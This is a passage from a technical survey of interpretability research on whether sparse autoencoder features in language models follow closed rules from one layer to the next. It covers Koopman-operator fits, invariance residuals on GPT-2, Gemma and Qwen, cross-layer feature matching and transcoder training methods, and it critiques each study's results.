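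These edits change the residual stream after the last layer. The network uses it to predict the next token, but later positions don't read from it. The results therefore show that the clusters affect the current prediction, but not that one cluster helps produce the next cluster.

### Why the sparse autoencoder did not help

Clustering SAE features instead of raw activations made no real difference in the easy version and worsened recovery in the other two. In the hard version, it did worse than assuming equal probabilities. This is evidence against the hope that sparse features automatically follow simpler laws than the activations they come from.

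However, X used only one small SAE and didn't vary its size or sparsity. The SAE had 128 features, of which up to 16 could be active at once. It was trained on two passes over 480 sequences, or about 19,000 activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. An SAE's code contains no information that the activation lacks, so it could have helped only by making the groups easier for K-means to find.

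Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success by grouping features instead of activations. The test network had learned from text that combined five hidden processes. Levinson trained TopK SAEs at 13 levels of sparsity and grouped features whose decoder directions lay close to a common subspace. In the best setting, each process had its own group, and a linear map from that group could predict the belief with an $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.89. Individual features were active in different regions of belief space, so a belief corresponded to a combination of features. Testing one feature at a time could therefore easily miss a rule that holds for the group.

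Levinson then searched Gemma-2-9B for similar groups. In five of 13 candidates, but in none of three random groups, position within the group's fitted triangle or pyramid predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Without known hidden states, however, no one can confirm that these positions are beliefs.

### Continuous beliefs in discrete clusters

X gave K-means the correct number of hidden states and used their true labels to name the clusters. Neither is available for a language model trained on ordinary text. With the wrong number of clusters, K-means could merge states that behave differently or split a state in ways that don't matter.

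Even four clusters, the right number, may be unsuitable, because the network sees only the tokens and has to work with beliefs about the hidden state. Guessing the most probable state under the ideal belief is right only 56 per cent of the time in the easy version and 38 per cent in the hard version, so no network that sees only the tokens could have four internal states that reliably mirror the hidden ones. The clusters were right 49 per cent of the time in the easy version and 29 per cent in the hard version.

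Suppose one text makes the first state 90 per cent likely and another makes it 55 per cent likely. K-means may put both activations in the same cluster, although they give different probabilities for the next state. The cluster then violates the Kemeny–Snell condition, even if the network's beliefs follow the exact rule. In the hard version, the beliefs vary little and have no obvious gaps between them. The failure there may come from the four clusters, and X accepts that the network could have a smoother representation.

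A test without clusters would decode the belief at each token, use the update formula to predict the belief at the next token, and compare that prediction with the belief decoded there. The control would be a predictor given the full activation, as in a closure test for layers, plus the next token.

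## Measurements of closure in trained language models

Even without known hidden states, a researcher can measure how well the features at one layer of a language model predict those at the next. Dhor and Chen did this for three models, using linear rules from Koopman theory, a branch of dynamical systems theory.

### The Koopman operator

In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed following functions of a system's state instead of the state itself. Let $\psi$ be a function that assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns it into the function that gives the value $\psi$ will have one step later:

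$$(\mathcal{K}\psi)(x) = \psi(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even if $F$ isn't, because the next value of $\psi_1 + \psi_2$ is the sum of their next values. But it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. To calculate with it, one needs a finite set of functions whose next values are all weighted sums of their present values. The operator acts as a matrix on the weighted sums of such a set, which form what *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021), a review, calls a Koopman-invariant subspace.

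The film-review example, where the layer computes $u' = uv$ and $v' = v$ from a number $u$ with mean 0 and an independent random sign $v$, shows how this differs from closure in general. Together, $u$ and $v$ are closed, because they are the whole state. But $uv$ is uncorrelated with both of them, so the best linear prediction of $u'$ explains none of its variance. Now add a third function, $w = uv$. Its next value is $u'v' = uv^2 = u$, which gives an exact linear rule:

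$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \\ w' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ w \end{pmatrix}.$$

Koopman invariance implies closure, since multiplying by a matrix is one kind of rule $g$. The reverse is false, since $u$ and $v$ are closed but not Koopman invariant before $w$ is added.

Adding functions of the state variables can make a nonlinear system linear, but not always. *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of nonlinear systems that become linear once one adds a few powers of one variable. In the logistic map, $x' = rx(1-x)$, adding powers never ends, because the next value of $x$ involves $x^2$, the next value of $x^2$ involves $x^4$, and each new power brings in one twice as high. Yet $x$ alone is closed,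 because it is the whole state. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) constructs counterexamples to the 2015 paper's claim that no finite set containing the state variables can be invariant if the system has several fixed points.

Linear rules may suit transformers better than these examples suggest. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* fits one linear map to all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B, using exam questions as input. Between layers 3 and 33, the map predicted the next activation with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but it failed completely on the first layer and reached only 0.73 on the last. Its overall error was 0.190, compared with at least 0.64 for a nonlinear method. Assuming that each layer changes nothing gave an error of 0.245, so much of the map's accuracy comes from the skip connection. The map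 was also fitted to full activations, and a smaller set of features might not be predicted as well.

### Fitting a linear rule to one layer

Because each layer applies a different function, each has its own Koopman operator, which researchers must estimate separately, as *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) points out. At a given layer, Dhor and Chen choose $N$ functions of the activation at one token position and collect them in a vector $\Psi(x)$. They then fit matrices $A$ and $B$ so that

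$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell,$$

where $u_\ell$ is now the attention output. The fit minimises the squared error over $M$ recorded transitions. The error that remains, relative to the size of the target, is the invariance residual:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \big\|\Psi(x_{\ell+1}^{(i)}) - A\,\Psi(x_\ell^{(i)}) - B\,u_\ell^{(i)}\big\|^2}{\sum_i \big\|\Psi(x_{\ell+1}^{(i)})\big\|^2}}.$$

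A residual of 0 means the rule is exact, and a rule that always predicts zero has a residual of 1. The residual is a ratio of lengths, so it must be squared to compare it with a fraction of variance. For example, a residual of 0.5 means the rule misses a quarter of the variance.

A zero residual requires more than invariance, although Dhor and Chen state that the two are equivalent. Their formula adds the attention output to the prediction, so the residual can be zero only if attention has the same effect whatever the present features are. Suppose that $v$ in the film-review example arrives through attention. For any fixed $v$, the next value $uv$ is a multiple of $u$, so $u$ meets their definition of invariance. But no sum of a multiple of $u$ and a multiple of $v$ predicts $uv$, so the residual is 1. A high residual may therefore mean only that the features and the attention output interact.

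### Recovering the spectrum

Each eigenvalue of $A$ is the number by which the layer multiplies some combination of the functions. In the three-function example, $v$ and $u + w$ keep their values, so each has eigenvalue 1, while $u - w$ changes sign at every layer and has eigenvalue −1. The set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. Replacing the functions with other combinations that span the same space changes $A$ but not its spectrum.

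Dhor and Chen's main theorem is that one can recover this spectrum from data. It assumes that the functions are invariant, that they are uncorrelated with the attention output, and that extreme values are rare, along with some technical conditions. With enough samples, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, no estimated eigenvalue is then off by more than

$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{N + \log(1/\delta)}{M}},$$

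where $C$ depends on the model and the functions. Four times as much data halves this bound, and they prove that no other method can improve on that rate. If the functions are not invariant, the matrix is only what *Shaping the Koopman dictionary by learning on the Grassmannian* (2025) calls a compression of the operator. Its spectrum then has an additional error that more data can't remove.

To test the rate, Dhor and Chen divided their texts into two halves, fitted a matrix to each and compared the spectra. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest difference between matched eigenvalues shrank in proportion to $M^{-0.506}$, close to the predicted $M^{-0.5}$. The median difference shrank more slowly, as $M^{-0.338}$. On GPT-2 small, the exponent for the largest difference was −0.286, so quadrupling the data reduced it by only about a third. Heavy-tailed activations and correlations within documents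 did not explain the shortfall. Dhor and Chen think the samples were too small for the theorem's rate to appear.

Another of their checks is less convincing than it looks. They added the logarithm of the activation's length to the functions and found an eigenvalue (1.137 in GPT-2 small) close to the factor by which that length grows at each layer (1.111), which they count as a successful prediction. But multiplying a length by 1.111 adds a constant to its logarithm, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1.

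The spectrum also depends on which functions the researcher picks. In the example, $v$ alone is invariant and has the single eigenvalue 1, while $u$, $v$ and $w$ together are invariant and have the eigenvalues 1, 1 and −1. The theorem guarantees that researchers who pick the same functions will find the same spectrum, but it gives no reason to pick those functions. This affects comparisons between models. Dhor and Chen fitted functions to each model separately and tested whether pairs of models had the same spectrum. The test separated all 36 pairs from different families, but also all nine pairs of Pythia-160M models that differed only in their random seed. Dhor and Chen attribute this to the mismatch between the functions fitted to each model.

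### Invariance and the SAE loss

Dhor and Chen conclude that SAE features are generally not invariant, because the SAE loss covers only one layer's activations. They infer that their theorem doesn't cover SAE features, and they give this as the reason dictionaries differ between seeds.

The last step doesn't follow, because a theorem that doesn't apply can't show that the features must vary. Invariance also wouldn't determine the individual features, since any invertible mixture of them spans the same space and has the same spectrum. When Dhor and Chen added a penalty for the invariance residual to SAE training, the spectrum became more reproducible but the features became less so.

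There is also evidence that some causes of feature instability lie within a single dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from one training run to predict which features will reappear with other seeds. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as predictors trained on those models' own results. Because instability can be predicted from a single run, it probably depends partly on how the features fit together at their own layer.

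### The residuals in three models

Dhor and Chen measured the residual on Wikipedia text for three sets of 32 functions:

- The spectral set combines the activation's leading principal components, the perpendicular directions in which it varies most, with random Fourier features, which are waves along random directions.
- The random set measures the activation along random perpendicular directions.
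- The SAE set contains the features of a public SAE that are active most often.

The SAEs were of the ReLU type for GPT-2 small, JumpReLU for Gemma-2-2B and TopK for Qwen3-8B-Base. At the middle layer of each model, the residuals were:

| Model | Spectral | Random | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.177 | 0.447 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.154 | 0.382 | 0.524 |

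The linear rule's squared error is 27 to 40 per cent for the SAE features and 2 to 9 per cent for the spectral set. In each model, the SAE features did worst at all three depths that Dhor and Chen examined. They suggest that SAE training may even select against invariance, because sparsity limits each feature to a few inputs, whereas closure requires other features to capture what those inputs become.

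Random directions are a hard baseline to beat because the skip connection carries them to the next layer with little change, which makes them easy to predict. SAE features pass through a nonlinear encoder, where a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the residual was 0.648 for the SAE features and 0.445 for their scores before the ReLU. Removing the nonlinear step thus eliminates about half of the squared residual, but the scores' residual was still higher than the 0.354 for random directions.

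Dhor and Chen also put the SAE at a disadvantage by applying the same functions at both layers. An SAE trained on layer 6 must then encode layer 7 activations too, although it was not trained on them.

### How whitening reverses the order

The residuals in the table are for whitened functions. Whitening replaces the 32 functions with 32 combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These span the same space and have the same spectrum. GPT-2's SAE features are the furthest from invariance by the whitened residuals but the closest by the unwhitened ones. Without whitening, their residual was 0.287, compared with 0.301 for the spectral set and 0.341 for the random one.

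Dhor and Chen argue that sparse features look closed because they are mostly zero, and zeros are easy to predict. The SAE features were active about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other two sets. This can't be the full explanation, because the residual is measured relative to the size of the target, so always predicting zero gives a residual of 1 however sparse the features are.

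Unequal variances are probably part of the reason. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, and the rule fails to predict 5 per cent of the first feature's variance and 80 per cent of the second's. The residual is $\sqrt{5.8/101} \approx 0.24$ without whitening, because the first feature accounts for almost all of the total variance, and $\sqrt{(0.05+0.80)/2} \approx 0.65$ with whitening, because both features count equally.

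A residual of exactly zero stays zero whichever combinations one uses, but a positive residual depends on how one weights them. Whitening makes the three sets more comparable by preventing any of them from scoring well through a few dominant features. But it also gives the weakest variations as much weight as the strongest, even if the network doesn't use the weakest ones.

### How the choice of features reverses it again

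The public SAEs have between about 16,000 and 65,000 features, so choosing 32 leaves out nearly all of them. Dhor and Chen compared five ways of choosing, with whitening throughout:

| Features chosen | SAE residual divided by spectral residual (median) |
|---|---|
| Most often active | 2.05 |
| At random from those that are ever active | 1.70 |
| Highest average activation | 1.36 |
| Highest variance | 0.70 |
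| One at a time, to explain the most variance | 0.63 |

In every comparison, the SAE features were further from invariance than the spectral set under the first two rules and closer under the last two. Dhor and Chen point out that choosing features by variance yields features close to the principal components, which the spectral set also contains.

The preregistered criterion for success was that the SAE features would have the highest residual and the spectral set the lowest, with clearly separated ranges, in at least 80 per cent of the 75 combinations of model, layer, number of features and selection rule. This happened in 49 per cent. Two of the five rules always reversed the order, so the result could not have been above 60 per cent. The results support the predicted order only for frequently active features, which are the ones researchers are most likely to read, and not for SAEs as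 a whole.

None of the five rules selects features for closure itself. Using closure as a criterion would mean searching the dictionary for the 32 features with the lowest residual, after excluding those that hardly ever change. Dhor and Chen give a similar warning about tuning their spectral functions, because a linear rule predicts nearly constant functions perfectly.

### What a linear fit to 32 features leaves open

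A dictionary can be perfectly closed even if 32 of its features give a poor result, because their next values may depend on features outside the 32. A small set can also be closed when a larger one is not, as in the film-review example, where $v$ is closed by itself but $u$ and $v$ together have no exact linear rule. So we cannot infer the residual of the full dictionary from that of a small selection.

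Testing all the features at once would need far more data. With 65,000 features, the rule that predicts each feature's next value has 65,000 coefficients in $A$ alone, so Dhor and Chen's roughly 107,000 samples for Qwen3-8B-Base would provide fewer than two per coefficient. A sparse rule, in which each feature depends on only a few others, might need much less data, but nobody knows in advance whether one exists.

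Dhor and Chen fit only linear rules, so a large residual could also come from a nonlinear relationship that a small neural network could learn, such as a product of two features. Linearly predicting the same SAE features from the full activation would help to distinguish this from missing information, but they don't report that control.

### A test on a known circuit

Dhor and Chen also tested whether the spectrum leads to useful explanations, using indirect-object identification, a task that researchers have studied closely in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.23 over 4,096 prompts.

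Each eigenvalue has a corresponding direction in the residual stream, called a Koopman mode. Dhor and Chen computed 128 modes from a spectral set at layer 9, deleted the ones that contributed most to the answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. They did the same with principal components and with random directions:

| Directions deleted | Principal components | Koopman modes | Random directions |
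|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% | at most 7% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% | at most 7% |

The modes thus carry information that the model uses, but principal components capture more of it. The modes also did not match the attention heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the task. Even 96 of the 128 modes reached an overlap of only 0.260 with the directions that the name-copying heads write to, compared with 0.125 for random subspaces and a target of 0.8. The choice of modes was also unstable, since the 16 most important modes from different samples of text spanned substantially different spaces, with a median agreement of 0.290.

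Dhor and Chen prove that modes and principal components must generally differ. Principal components are always at right angles to each other, while the eigenvectors of $A$ are at right angles only if $A$ is a normal matrix. The fitted matrices were far from normal in all three models. From this and the experiment, they conclude that the parts of a model researchers can identify reliably are not the parts they can interpret.

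The theorem shows that the two sets of directions differ, but as Dhor and Chen acknowledge, it doesn't show that principal components will have more influence on a given task. The deletion test measures a direction's influence on the answer, not how easy it is to interpret, and principal components are often hard to interpret. Because the modes came from the spectral set, the experiment doesn't show how SAE features chosen for closure would perform.

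Principal components may have an advantage because the test is local. They describe where the activation varies most at one layer, which may not be what matters several layers later. Dhor and Chen checked this by using equal numbers of modes and principal components to predict activations at later layers. On a scale where the best possible set of directions scores 0 and a random set scores 1, the gap in favour of principal components fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, but the modes never did better than the principal components.

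## Methods that link or train features across layers

The SAEs that Dhor and Chen measured were each trained on a single layer, so any closure in them was a by-product. Other methods relate features across layers, either by pairing them after training or by changing the training itself. The latest of these training methods come close to optimising closure.

### Pairing features by direction

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, start from the idea that neighbouring layers contain much the same features in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, needs only the weights of the two dictionaries and no text. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$ at one layer and $d'_j$ that of feature $j$ at the next. In its simplest form, the method finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

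$$\sum_i \big\|d_i - d'_{\pi(i)}\big\|^2.$$

Matching features one-to-one across two layers is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it. Activations grow longer with depth, and in JumpReLU dictionaries this growth shows up in the thresholds but not in the decoder directions. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divide the encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged and puts the decoder directions at both layers on the scale of the real activations.

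They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B by having another language model compare written descriptions of the paired features. It judged almost none of the pairs in the first ten layers to have the same meaning, and many more in later layers. The poor early results were partly due to differences in the dictionaries' L0, which ranged from 59 to 141 over the first five layers. Dictionaries with more similar L0 gave better results there.

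In a second test, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer. They encoded the activation before it, reordered the features according to the pairing, and decoded them with the next layer's decoder. From about layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But it reconstructed the next activation no better than a simpler procedure that also skips the layer and decodes the features with their own decoder. The test therefore mainly shows that these layers don't change the residual stream much.

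Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one requirement and work backwards. For each feature after a layer, they look for the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity in the stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. They interpret the results as follows:

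| Similarity to the earlier stream | Similarity to the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the feature passed through unchanged |
| high | high | the layer processed an existing feature |
| low | high | the layer created the feature |
| low | low | unexplained |

Repeating this matching layer by layer gives a flow graph of a feature's history. To test whether the links are causal, Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's predecessor from the activation and recorded whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match switched it off more often than removing a random one of the five best matches.

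This experiment shows that a later feature depends on its predecessor, but closure requires that the present features together are enough to predict the later one. In the film-review example, where the layer multiplies $u$ by a random sign, the direction of $u$ is the same before and after the layer, so SAE Match would pair it with itself perfectly, even though $u$ explains none of the variance of its next value.

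Closed features can also have misleading matches. Suppose a layer swaps two coordinates, so that $x_1' = x_2$ and $x_2' = x_1$, and the features at both layers are the coordinates. These features are exactly closed, but matching by direction pairs $x_1$ with $x_1'$, whose value comes from $x_2$. A good match shows that a direction persists across layers, but does not show what determines the value along it.

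### Training for sparse connections

Even if the present features determine the next ones, the rule may be unreadable because each feature depends on thousands of others. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by training two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Write $z^x$ and $z^y$ for their codes and $k$ for the number of active features in each. The loss is

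$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \|y-\hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z^y_i}{\partial z^x_j}\right|.$$

The derivatives measure how the output code changes with the input code when the output code is computed by decoding the input code, running the MLP and encoding the result. Only derivatives between active features can be nonzero, so for $k = 32$ there are at most 1,024 to compute per token. Computing them for every pair of features would be impractical for a batch of text, since each side has tens of thousands of features. Training a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

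On Pythia-410M, a penalty of about $\lambda = 0.5$ greatly reduced the number of large derivatives while preserving the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs do. Nearly all the damage from larger penalties was to the output dictionary.

A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from active input features, whose median value was 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of feature pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. Since most pairs hardly interact, this figure is less informative about strong connections.

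No term in this loss compares the code predicted from $\hat x$ with the code of the real output. The reconstruction terms keep the difference small only indirectly. Sparse connections and closure are separate properties, as a small example shows. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with mean zero and equal variance, and let the layer compute

$$x_1' = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2.$$

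| Features at both layers | Connections | Unexplained variance of next features |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.64 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 4 | 0 |
| $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-2x_2$ | 2 | 0 |

The feature $x_1$ alone has the fewest possible connections, but it leaves out most of what determines its next value. The other two sets are closed. In the last one, the first feature keeps its value and the second changes sign, so each depends only on itself. Linear closure can't distinguish between these two sets because they span the same space, but counting connections can, so the two criteria could work well together.

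Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, propose a benchmark for how many connections a pair of dictionaries needs:

1. Rank all connections between the two dictionaries by how strongly the earlier feature influences the later one.
2. Keep only the top $n$. Compute each later feature from the earlier features still connected to it, by decoding those features, running the layers in between and encoding the result.
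3. Decode the later features, run the rest of the model, and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
4. Repeat for many values of $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better.

The end of the curve, where all connections remain, is close to a closure test. There, the later code comes entirely from the earlier one, so the divergence includes the effect of anything the earlier code left out. It also includes the later dictionary's reconstruction error, which one could measure separately.

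Most of the experiments used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5 per cent better than ordinary TopK SAEs when summed over the model's MLPs, doing better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues also introduced Staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier layers plus new ones, so a feature that persists across layers can keep a single entry.

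Whether Staircase SAEs need fewer connections depends on the scoring. The absolute score is the area itself, and the relative score divides it by the number of possible connections. Each layer of a staircase is larger than the last, so this number grows quickly. Across whole transformer blocks, as multiples of the values for ordinary TopK SAEs, the results were:

| Block | Absolute score | Possible connections | Relative score |
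|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.26 | 20 | 0.11 |

In the last block, the Staircase SAE's absolute score is more than twice as bad, but its relative score is nine times better because it has twenty times as many possible connections. Over all blocks, its absolute score is 29 per cent worse and its relative score is 63 per cent better. On GPT-2 small, the relative score improves by 38.7 per cent, less than the 50 per cent that doubling the number of possible connections would produce alone. The absolute score matters more to someone who has to read the connections.

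A more ambitious design removes most connections during training. In the replacement model of jacobcd52, in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, each feature's value is a function of a weighted sum of a small set of earlier features. Training learns this set as a mask that is the same for every text. The loss has four terms:

- the reconstruction error when the dictionaries read the original activations, as usual;
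- the reconstruction error when each feature reads only its selected predecessors;
- a faithfulness term, meant to keep the sparse version close to the original model's computation;
- a penalty on the number of connections.

In this sparse mode, the original model supplies only its first-layer vectors, attention patterns and normalisation scales. This is a demanding test of closure because earlier features must predict later ones through the whole network, without fresh activations to correct them.

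On the six-layer Pythia-70M, error fell as the number of connections rose, but it was still higher than with ordinary dictionaries even when every connection was allowed. jacobcd52 attributes this gap to each layer passing its error on to the next. Many features also never became active, including in the ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison, so the high error isn't all due to a lack of closure.

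The connections were often sensible but numerous. One feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 predecessors, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. The dictionary had split "of" into many features where one would have been enough.

### From the model's output to the next code

A different approach trains features for their effect on the rest of the network. In 2024, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the model's next-token probabilities close to their original values when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The dictionary is then less likely to include features for variance that doesn't affect the model's output.

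As the film-review example showed, preserving the output doesn't guarantee closure. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained several kinds of dictionary on eight language models and measured both how well it preserved the output and how predictable it made the next layer. For the second measurement, they fitted a linear map from the features' scores at one layer, before the selection of the largest, to the scores at the next. The results for GPT-2 small include:

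| Method | KL divergence of the output | Next scores explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.087 | 0.313 |
| Transcoder | 0.081 | 0.333 |
| One encoder shared by all layers | 0.102 | 0.270 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.058 | 0.327 |
| Sparse-to-sparse transcoder | 0.056 | 0.543 |

End-to-end training preserved the output much better than ordinary training but hardly made neighbouring layers more predictable. Forcing all layers to use the same encoder made both measures worse.

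The last row is Kaneko and colleagues' own method, in which the features at each layer learn to predict those at the next. Training has two phases. In the first, the transcoders use 64 active features to predict the next layer's full activation, or the model's output in the case of the last layer. In the second, they use only 32, and training goes backwards from the last layer. The last layer again learns to preserve the output. Each earlier layer decodes its features into a predicted activation $\hat x_{\ell+1}$, encodes that with the next layer's encoder, and minimises

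$$\big\|\varphi_{\ell+1}(\hat x_{\ell+1}) - \varphi_{\ell+1}(x_{\ell+1})\big\|^2.$$

This is the squared prediction error that a closure test uses, for one rule $g_\ell$ that decodes, encodes and keeps the 32 largest scores. The rule receives no attention output, so it can't predict information that attention brings in from other tokens.

Training backwards gives each layer a fixed target, because the next layer's transcoder no longer changes. It also means the output ultimately determines what is worth predicting. The method resembles merging activations that have the same future, except that a simple encoder learns to approximate the part of the future it can predict.

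Across the eight models, the average $R^2$ was 0.587. A control that assumed the next activation equals the current one reached 0.323, so the skip connection accounts for a good part of the score but not all of it. In another control, the second phase kept the full activation as its target, and the features of neighbouring layers corresponded much less closely, so the gain comes from predicting the next code and not from the extra training.

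These $R^2$ figures come from a linear map that took the scores of all features as input, active or not. There are 16 times as many scores as dimensions in the activation, so the scores normally determine the activation completely. The figures therefore show how well a linear map can predict the next scores from nearly all the information in the layer, which doesn't measure closure. A closure test would use only the 32 active features. It could report the second-phase loss on new text, divided by the variance of the target codes.

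Kaneko and colleagues also tested the features on tasks outside the training objective, using them to make generated text more positive or negative and to improve answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For the same amount of change in the model's output probabilities, their features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 comparisons. Training them on Gemma-2-2B took 12.3 hours, compared with 8.2 for an ordinary SAE and 50 for an end-to-end one.

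### Penalising the closure error

Dhor and Chen add a closure term to the ordinary SAE loss, so that one dictionary has to reconstruct activations and follow a linear rule at the same time:

$$\|x_\ell-\hat x_\ell\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z_\ell) + \gamma\,\big\|z_{\ell+1} - A z_\ell - B u_\ell\big\|^2.$$

The same encoder produces $z_\ell$ and $z_{\ell+1}$, and training learns the matrices $A$ and $B$ together with the dictionary. They trained dictionaries of 3,072 features on transitions from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 and three random seeds for each. Their main version was a TopK SAE with 32 active features, which prevents the penalty from changing L0. The results were:

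| Measure | No penalty | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance residual | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Difference between spectra from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| FVU | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Features that are ever active | 77% | 58% |
| Similarity of features between seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The linear rule's squared error was 19 per cent without the penalty and 11 per cent with it, and the spectrum became 41 per cent more reproducible. The penalty can therefore make features noticeably more closed without ruining the reconstruction, at least at one layer of a small model.

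Some of the improvement may come from a smaller dictionary, because the number of live features fell by about a quarter. An ordinary SAE with the same number of live features would be a useful control.

The lower similarity between seeds suggests that closure does not determine which dictionary is right. As in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the penalty does not favour one description of a closed set over another. A further penalty on the number of large entries in $A$ might help, by favouring features that depend on few others.

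The results with ReLU dictionaries were weaker. At the chosen setting, the spectrum became 22 per cent more reproducible, but the features became slightly less invariant, with the residual rising from 0.413 to 0.435. Dhor and Chen argue from the TopK experiment that a lack of invariance makes spectra hard to reproduce, but the ReLU result counts against such a simple explanation.

At $\gamma = 10$, the TopK dictionaries collapsed. In all three runs, only about 120 of the 3,072 features (4 per cent) were ever active. The closure term alone has a trivial solution. If the same 32 features are active with the same values on every token, setting $A$ to the identity matrix and $B$ to zero predicts the next code perfectly, although the code contains no information about the text. The reconstruction term penalises this solution, because a constant code can rebuild only a constant activation. But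 when $\gamma$ is large enough, the gain in predictability outweighs the loss in reconstruction.

The loss as written can also be lowered by rescaling. Halving every feature value and doubling the decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the closure term to a quarter. Fixing the length of the decoder directions, as Kaneko and colleagues do, prevents this. Dividing the closure term by the variance of the next features would also remove the benefit of rescaling, and a nearly constant code would no longer get a low error merely because it varies little.

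The sparse-to-sparse method guards against constant codes in a different way. When a layer learns to predict the next code, that code is already fixed and varies from text to text, so a constant code would predict it badly. But the method's second phase has no reconstruction term, and when Kaneko and colleagues trained for reconstruction and prediction of the next code together, training repeatedly became unstable.

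## The argument for the criterion and the objections to it

Training can make features more closed, at some cost in reconstruction. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on why anyone should want closed features. The argument for using closure to choose features has three premises:

1. To explain a computation in terms of features is to give rules that lead from earlier features to later ones.
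2. Such rules exist only if the features are closed.
3. Few useful sets of features are closed.

If all three are true, closure should guide the choice of features, because explanation requires it and most candidates lack it.

### Does an explanation need rules?

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights, activation functions and vectors account for everything a network does, but don't give people any understanding of it. Features are supposed to provide an account that people can follow. If people always have to go back to the activations to work out the next features, the features label the computation without explaining it.

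Some uses of features don't involve explanation. A company that monitors a model for signs of fraud needs a feature that is active when fraud occurs, whether or not anyone can predict the feature's next value. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the state is a pair $(u, v)$ and the only feature is $u$. If the task is to report $u$, the feature provides everything the task needs, even if the next step swaps $u$ and $v$. After the swap, the feature's new value is the old $v$, which the original feature doesn't contain.

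A more direct objection is that explaining a single answer may not require a general rule. An attribution graph describes how one model produced one output from one prompt. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that for one precisely defined behaviour it is hard to demand more than a causal account. But they argue that researchers almost never want only this, because they see a small sample of what a model does and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after further training.

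One example is a task from psychology in which a child sees two shapes and two faces. The child has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. If the child solves it by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. An account that covers only the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

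Even an explanation of one prompt makes some general claims. Saying that a model answered "Paris" because a France feature was active implies that it would probably have answered differently without that feature. This requires a rule that holds at least for activations near the original one. The premise is therefore sound if the rule has to cover only the inputs the explanation is about.

One could also give up on exact rules and add an error term, as attribution graphs do with their error nodes:

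$$z_{\ell+1} = g_\ell(z_\ell) + e_\ell.$$

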